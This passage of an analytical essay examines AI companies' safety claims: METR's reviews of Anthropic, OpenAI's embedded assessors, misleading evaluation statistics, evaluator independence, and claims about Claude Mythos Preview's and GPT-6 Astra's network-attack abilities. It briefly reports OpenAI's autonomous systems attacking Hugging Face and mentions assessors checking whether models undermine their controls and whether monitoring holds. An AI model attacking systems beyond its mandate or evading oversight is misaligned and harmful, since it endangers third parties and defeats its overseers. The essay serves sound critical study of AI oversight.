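In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, which agrees with the public version. But it added privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader of the public sentence would have thought Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when it had only judged one less likely than not. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been the more informative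 description.

Whether a model is just under or just over a threshold matters if the company has promised to act at that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

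In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems after details emerged of an attack by the company's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) collects what OpenAI and its staff said about the programme on the company's website, at a conference and on social media. The assessors described their terms separately, most fully in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

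| What OpenAI or its staff said | What the assessors' terms allow |
|---|---|
| Evaluators would have "employee-like access" (Altman, September) | Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to this |
| Assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (announcement) | Transluce gets a handful of models and a selection of internal tests; it can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
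| OpenAI is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models (Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance) | Apollo Research, another assessor, must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who approaches it without OpenAI's prior approval |
| The programme will "give people a clearer view" of how laboratories manage risk (announcement) | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

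The three November statements are defensible, largely because of the word "some". Only Altman's September promise conflicts with the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling an accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's pledge. A reporter who saw only the November page would have found nothing to dispute. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep the September promise.

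### How a true figure can mislead

Laws against false safety statements give companies a reason to keep their numbers accurate, but readers can still easily draw the wrong conclusions from them.

The company behind the invented email assistant might announce that the new version suffers "75% fewer successful attacks" than the old one. Because this is a relative reduction, it could describe products with very different attack success rates.

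| Old success rate | New success rate | Attacks that still succeed, per 10,000 malicious messages |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 12% | 3% | 300 |
| 0.04% | 0.01% | 1 |

A buyer could reasonably reject the product in the top row and accept the one in the bottom row, even though both have the same headline.

The reduction also depends on how persistent the attacker is. In the middle row, if each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 72% chance of getting through at least once with the old version (1 − 0.88¹⁰) and a 26% chance with the new one (1 − 0.97¹⁰), a reduction of 64%. Over a hundred attempts, the old version almost certainly fails and the new one fails 95% of the time, so the reduction is only about 5%. Real attempts are not independent, since some attacks will never work however often the attacker rewords them, but a company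 that tests one attempt at a time will report the single-attempt reduction, which is the largest.

Ratios depend on their baseline even when an outside evaluator calculates them. METR later estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, making the later rise look too steep. The article's headline also omits METR's stated limit that the doubling applied to well-specified tasks.

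*A weak comparison* can make a new model look better than it is, as when Anthropic measured Claude 3 Opus against year-old GPT-4 scores. In tests of dangerous abilities, companies instead have an incentive to compare a model with a more capable one, which makes it look safer. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring website AI Lab Watch, gives an example from 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But it had said that Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities, so a weaker model could still be dangerous. Google DeepMind reported its biological tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human comparison, so readers could not tell whether the model did better or worse than an expert.

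*The choice of benchmark* matters because companies have dozens to choose from. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported results on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four, but could not tell. A benchmark can also be too narrow to support a company's conclusion. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) warns policymakers that companies often test systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about what those systems can do. DeepMind's published evidence on whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help someone make a biological weapon consisted of six multiple-choice tests. DeepMind also mentioned open-ended testing but gave no results.

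Test conditions can affect a score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on a general knowledge test when prompted to reason in steps. Without this step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 87.2% and Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so most of GPT-4o's apparent lead came from the method. In its caption, OpenAI disclosed how it had tested GPT-4o but obscured that the other models had been tested without step-by-step reasoning.

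In safety tests, a company may benefit from testing badly. Testers who want to know what a model could do for a determined attacker have to get its best performance out of it, by giving it the right tools, letting it try again and correcting trivial errors of format. If they don't, the model looks weaker and therefore safer. AI Lab Watch collected several cases:

| Test | Company's first result | Later or outside result | What changed |
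|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, ability to do AI research | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind counted several attempts instead of one |
| Meta, one set of hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods |
| Anthropic, a subset of AI research tasks, Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR had tested the same model with its own methods |

Meta gave bad evidence but correctly concluded that its model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. That may well be true, but Anthropic did not explain why, so readers cannot tell whether a fault in the testing caused the difference.

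When a company reports a test result without a threshold, readers have no basis for disputing its conclusion. OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level exercises. One of its products, Deep Research, solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would have been sufficient. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its biological tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said one biology test was so easy that it could no longer rule out danger. When it reported on the Claude 4 models, it stated only that they were below the threshold on that test.

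A published figure can be accurate but measure something other than what readers assume. Anthropic's survey of its staff suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks Anthropic to explain what the number means and suggests that a third party should run such surveys. Brinsa reports that by October 2026, staff were estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two figures can differ because an employee may set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day but still wait just as long for the result.

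### What outside reviewers found

Stein-Perlman reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly don't support the companies' claims. The criticism is more about missing reasoning than bad results. For example, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biological tests and did well on the fourth, which looks more like evidence of danger than of safety. OpenAI may have had a good reason to conclude otherwise, but it did not publish one.

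The review has limits. Stein-Perlman wrote it alone from public documents, and it covers models from early 2025. Stein-Perlman acknowledges cherry-picking the examples of poor testing because the companies publish too little for a systematic study. The review therefore shows that these problems occurred at leading companies, but not how common they were.

METR has since found a similar fault in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR (2026) judged that the section on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. This correction was possible because METR reviewed a private draft and Anthropic was willing to revise it, advantages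 that Stein-Perlman did not have.

Some audits look at companies' words instead of their test results. The George Washington University press release *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study by Michael Moreno and Susan Ariel Aaronson of the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The researchers read the companies' websites and technical documents and questioned the chatbots. None of the four companies explained on its website how responsible AI shaped its chatbot, or named anyone accountable for harm. In technical documents from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, terms connected with responsible AI made up 0.004% of the words.

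That percentage itself has no baseline. It means four words in every 100,000, but a document could describe hundreds of safety tests without using the terms on the researchers' list. The chatbots also gave vague answers about fairness and democratic values, which the university presents as a sign that such principles played no part in their training. This is weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable sources on how they were trained. The headline is also a problem because only Google and OpenAI used the language of responsible AI on their websites, which left little rhetoric to compare with reality for DeepSeek and xAI, the maker of Grok. The finding that no company named an accountable person is more useful, because anyone can check it.

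Indexes give a broader but less detailed picture. The expert panel that graded nine companies in 2026 gave none of them better than a C+. The item-by-item scores are often more informative than the totals. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquires training data. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini has a sentence on the subject that lists publicly available information, material from partners, and contributions from users and trainers. That sentence would fit almost any large model, though a casual reader might take it for disclosure.

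Companies can usually reply to these indexes, and their replies need the same scrutiny as their announcements. For its safety index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked OpenAI about outside testing before release. OpenAI named the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said the testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. It added that it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decides what is relevant, so readers of a card cannot tell whether it omits an outside finding.

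More standardized reporting would make such gaps easier to see. *Audit Cards* (2025) and a similar project called STREAM both propose what a report should contain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with the STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests, and recommends more transparency where reporting is still limited. *Audit Cards* found that most of the evaluation reports it examined left out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model.

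### Who controls an outside test

Outside tests are the obvious remedy when readers cannot check a company's documents. OpenAI has supported them on early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it had outsiders assess deception, hacking and several other risks. But outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this was too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face incident. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on whether its staff would notice a problem.

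In October 2026, Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that it cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators, who could publish their conclusions. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

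Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on Anthropic's employee-level access for researchers, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures as examples. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

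OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether training rewards this. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR has also tentatively agreed to examine OpenAI's monitoring systems again. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

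OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the common rules, which let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. OpenAI's right to redact appears wider than Anthropic's, since in Transluce's case it covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. Apollo did obtain the important limit that OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

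Each of these rights has a reasonable purpose, and each could also keep an important fact from the public.

| Company's right | Legitimate reason | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Redact confidential information | Protects customers and trade secrets; keeps attack methods from criminals | The evidence that would let others dispute a conclusion |
| Ask for a delay | Gives engineers time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it | A bad result until customers have bought the product |
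| Bar results about internal-only models | Keeps unreleased products secret from rivals | Problems in the company's most capable models |
| Confirm what employees said before the evaluator publishes it | Prevents a mistaken or casual remark from becoming a finding | Problems that staff know about but nobody has written down |
| Approve the evaluator's staff | Screens for security risks and conflicts of interest | Questions that only a sceptical expert would ask |
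| Decide on requests for more access | Limits the number of people who can see sensitive systems | Anything in a system the evaluator never sees |

The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious. Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests largely on risks that arise before release, a period Transluce cannot report on publicly. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's executives will read it. If Transluce found a severe problem, the public would have to trust the committee to act.

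The rule on confirming employees' remarks still lets Apollo publish a finding from a conversation if it can establish the fact independently, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, thought access to staff was far too narrow. She told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

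Both companies let evaluators describe the limits on their work, which may be the most valuable term in either arrangement. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its own conclusions. Readers still won't know what the refused access would have shown, but they will know which conclusions to treat with caution.

### A published conclusion with redacted evidence

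The largest assessment so far shows how much a redaction right can matter. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Brinsa notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

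METR published its conclusions on November 5. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The work had begun before the October announcement, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the result, whereas the redactions it announced for METR's embedded staff were limited to narrow categories.

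Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since an account of how a company doubled its pace would help every rival, and a faster race could itself be dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

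METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it was free to share its overall conclusions about risk. This gives readers more information than a system card, where a company can leave out an entire test without saying so. But other researchers cannot recalculate METR's estimate from the full evidence, so trust in the published conclusion depends largely on METR's competence and independence.

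### Payment, access and independence

Evaluators can depend on a company for money, access or both. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company admitted when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. In its October post, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Losing one client would presumably do little harm to a firm as large as Accenture, but it might matter more to the staff responsible for that client.

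Goodfire's position is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contract job, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's interest is a reason to worry about the relationship, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

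METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, and METR took none from Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It does accept free tokens, the units in which companies measure the use of a model, and mostly used Anthropic's for data analysis. An evaluator with a larger budget could pay for its own tokens, but it still could not see internal records that a company refused to show.

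METR has assessed the leading American models with the permission of the companies that make them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement covered Chinese models that anyone can download. All three covered DeepSeek models, and one also covered Alibaba's Qwen models.

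*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that comparing METR to bank examiners is misleading because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

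METR reported that Anthropic's February argument fell short and that the company might have crossed a warning threshold by July. These findings show that METR will publish some conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, but they don't show whether it softened or dropped others.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. METR acknowledged that its relationships with the companies had influenced some of its decisions. It set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims. Companies could also withdraw without the public being told, so the public may never learn of an assessment that ended early because it was going badly. A favourable report published under these terms can still be good evidence about the company it covers.

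## Claims that a model is too dangerous to release

Many critics of the AI industry trust a company's warnings that its own product is dangerous less than they trust ordinary advertising, because the company is also telling customers how powerful the product is. Such warnings would normally be easier to believe, since the company seems to be speaking against its interests.

### Whether fear sells

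A customer who hears that a model can break into banks may well conclude that it can also write good software. A dangerous model makes a better headline than a benchmark score. If lawmakers respond by requiring licences or tests, a company worth billions can pay for them more easily than a start-up can.

In 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying". Both critics had interests too, since Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from rules against doing so, and Ng ran a fund that invested in AI start-ups.

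The companies reply that they believe what they say. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI in 2021 partly over its approach to safety, before Anthropic had anything to sell. Silence could also do harm by leaving software makers less time to prepare. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company wanted to give the makers of critical software a head start before similar models became widely available. But both sides tend to overestimate what proof of sincerity would settle, because a company can sincerely believe a warning and still be wrong.

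Frightening people may also be poor marketing. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) points out that by the 1930s airlines kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because these might remind people of crashes. Investors and corporate buyers may take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, while everyone else learns only that AI is frightening. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good. Amodei blames this distrust on the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it promised. Such surveys measure distrust but not its cause, so they can't show whether Gioino or Amodei is right. Anthropic's warnings had not made it especially visible by 2025, when OpenAI still received about five times as much coverage.

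### The precedent of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. The company cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam, and called its decision an experiment. Journalists soon described the model in headlines as too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check claims about the model without access to it.

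OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had published their own model of the same size. OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

GPT-2 is a weak example of a false alarm, though people often cite it as one. OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible, and it released the model in stages partly to find out. Nine months without obvious misuse of the smaller versions tells us only a little about what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. The students' copy is better evidence against the policy, because it shows that withholding the model delayed others by a few months at most. GPT-2 also shows how quickly a hedged worry can turn into a flat statement of danger. Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, faced a similar decision at Anthropic seven years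 later.

### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of this programme, contained several danger claims:

- AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding flaws in software and taking advantage of them.
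- The new model had already turned up "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", with at least some in each of the main operating systems and browsers.
- It would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to people with no commitment to safety.
- The fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to sell models of the same class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. Its position was therefore more conditional than "too dangerous to release" suggests.

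The announcement was also recognisably a product launch. It included the model's coding benchmark scores, offered participants up to $100 million in credits, and gave the price they would pay afterwards. It also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

Carlini and colleagues gave more detail for specialists. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to write exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of a flaw, for a set of Firefox browser flaws that Mozilla had since fixed. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the new model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

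Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and acknowledged that this made some claims "difficult to verify". As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld documents and promised to release the documents later. A fingerprint matches only one exact text, so once a document is released, anyone will be able to confirm that Anthropic had it in April. The fingerprints cannot show how serious a flaw is or how many others there are.

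The evidence of how serious the flaws were came from contractors, who reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic estimated that if that rate held for the remaining reports, they included over a thousand more critical flaws. Chance alone would move the 89% by only four or five points in a sample of this size. Selection is a bigger worry, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings for human review, so the 198 may not resemble the thousands that no contractor had checked.

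Some readers soon repeated these claims without attributing them. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Anthropic announced the model, but then states as fact that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

### Sceptics and the first outside tests

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but wanted to know the test conditions and how much people had helped. The sceptic thought a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate looked like "planting seeds in the hype garden". Marcus adds that an AI system can cause harm without being generally intelligent. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, responds to critics who thought his explainer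 video was too alarmist, and puts himself at "50/50" on the question.

The UK government's AI Security Institute published some of the missing test conditions in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

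The testers gave Mythos Preview access to a network with weak defences and no security team, told it to attack, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished the same simulation equally often. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute believes the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. OpenAI had sold GPT-5.5 to the general public without a catastrophe, so sceptics could reasonably ask why Mythos Preview needed special treatment.

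Part of the answer is that the institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute later tested a newer one.

| Model | The Last Ones (company network) | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, version given to partners | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

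Ten attempts is a small sample. Two equally good models would show a gap as large as three against six by chance more than a third of the time, so this table is not enough to show that the released version was better.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into a single index. The version of Mythos Preview given to partners scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

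The trend was already steep. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of security tasks models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model that was seven months early would handle tasks about 2.8 times as long (2 to the power of 7/4.7). This is only a rough guide to the size of the jump because it mixes two different measures. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model fit the trend given its greater size, but that hacking ability had still crossed a worrying threshold.

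The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the arrival of Mythos Preview and a large increase in spending on finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on running them.

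Epoch AI describes two pieces of evidence for this. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, and AISLE sells its own AI security tools. The second piece of evidence comes from the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, who had no such product to sell. They had reportedly already used several AI scanners on curl before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

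Companies in Anthropic's programme were more impressed. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

A fair comparison would give old and new models the same code and the same budget. Anthropic came fairly close by running its models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest types, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. In the Firefox test, by contrast, Mythos Preview produced about 90 times as many working exploits as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's runs may have cost more, so the crash ratio could overstate the gain on a fixed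 budget.

Epoch AI concluded that the improvement in exploiting flaws was real and large, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. Both could still help a company a good deal, because its engineers have to read every report.

### General release, nine weeks later

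On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. The same day, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

The release after nine weeks fits two explanations. The danger may never have been serious, or Anthropic may have developed the safeguards it said in April it would need before selling such models. The timing alone is weak evidence for either. Evidence about how well the safeguards work would be more useful, but much of it comes from the companies.

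In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", the top level of danger in its framework. A model can reach this level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still got through, and real attackers can keep trying.

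In April Anthropic treated danger as a reason to keep a model from the public, but by November OpenAI was openly selling GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it rated Critical.

### The December tests

On December 1 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike the network in The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted weakness. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the totals at 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

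If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate under about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But all twelve runs attacked the same network, so they show that the result is repeatable but don't show how often the model would succeed against other networks.

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- The testers switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
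- Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The last condition makes an attack easier in some ways but also harder in others, since a smaller network offers fewer ways in. The institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the test required. It agreed with OpenAI's Critical rating.

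Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside assessment, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The two findings are compatible if Irregular's targets were harder, or if the setup error mattered. The institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it, which should help settle this.

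News stories emphasised the fastest run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with the record of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, and gave the median of 15.4 hours and $168 further down. Carlini and colleagues had been more careful with a similar figure in April. They reported that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, but warned that the figure makes sense only in hindsight. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

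The institute might also benefit from alarming results, because they make its work look more important. But its test could also produce results that weren't alarming, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute also disclosed the setup error, even though the error weakens its headline finding.

### Which of the April claims held up

The December results are relevant to Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would spread, but they do not confirm its claims about Mythos Preview because they concern OpenAI's models. In the table, "unsupported" means that public evidence does not establish the claim, though it may still be true.

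| Anthropic's claim in April | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is far better than earlier models at exploiting flaws | Supported | Epoch AI's index puts it about seven months ahead of trend |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Mostly supported | Recorded flaws rose sharply, but the totals come from Anthropic and its partners |
| It is a leap forward in finding flaws | Unsupported | Spending rose at the same time, and curl gained little |
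| AI can surpass all but the most skilled humans | Untested | Partners gave opinions, but not the results of a direct contest |
| People without security training can use it to produce exploits | Untested | The examples were Anthropic's own engineers |
| Similar abilities will soon spread | Supported for rival companies | OpenAI's models have since passed harder tests |
| The fallout could be severe | Untested | The precautions may have changed the outcome |

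Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. This is consistent with the original claim of thousands, but the count comes from the same company.

It is less certain whether such abilities will spread to people outside any company's control. The AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautioned that this finding does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

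The last row is the hardest to judge. Anthropic wrote that the harm "could" happen, and it set up Project Glasswing to prevent it. If few serious attacks follow, the threat may have been small or the precautions may have worked.

Early signs are mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, which had contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch. On November 3, Martin reported that companies were fixing record numbers of flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that attackers were often using cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin,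 *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The centre's account supports a general worry about AI and hacking, but it is not evidence that models as capable as Mythos Preview were behind the attacks.

### What a motive can show

A company that benefits from fear might issue a warning whether or not the threat is real, so its warning is only weak evidence of the threat, as in the earlier example of a firm that sells protection.

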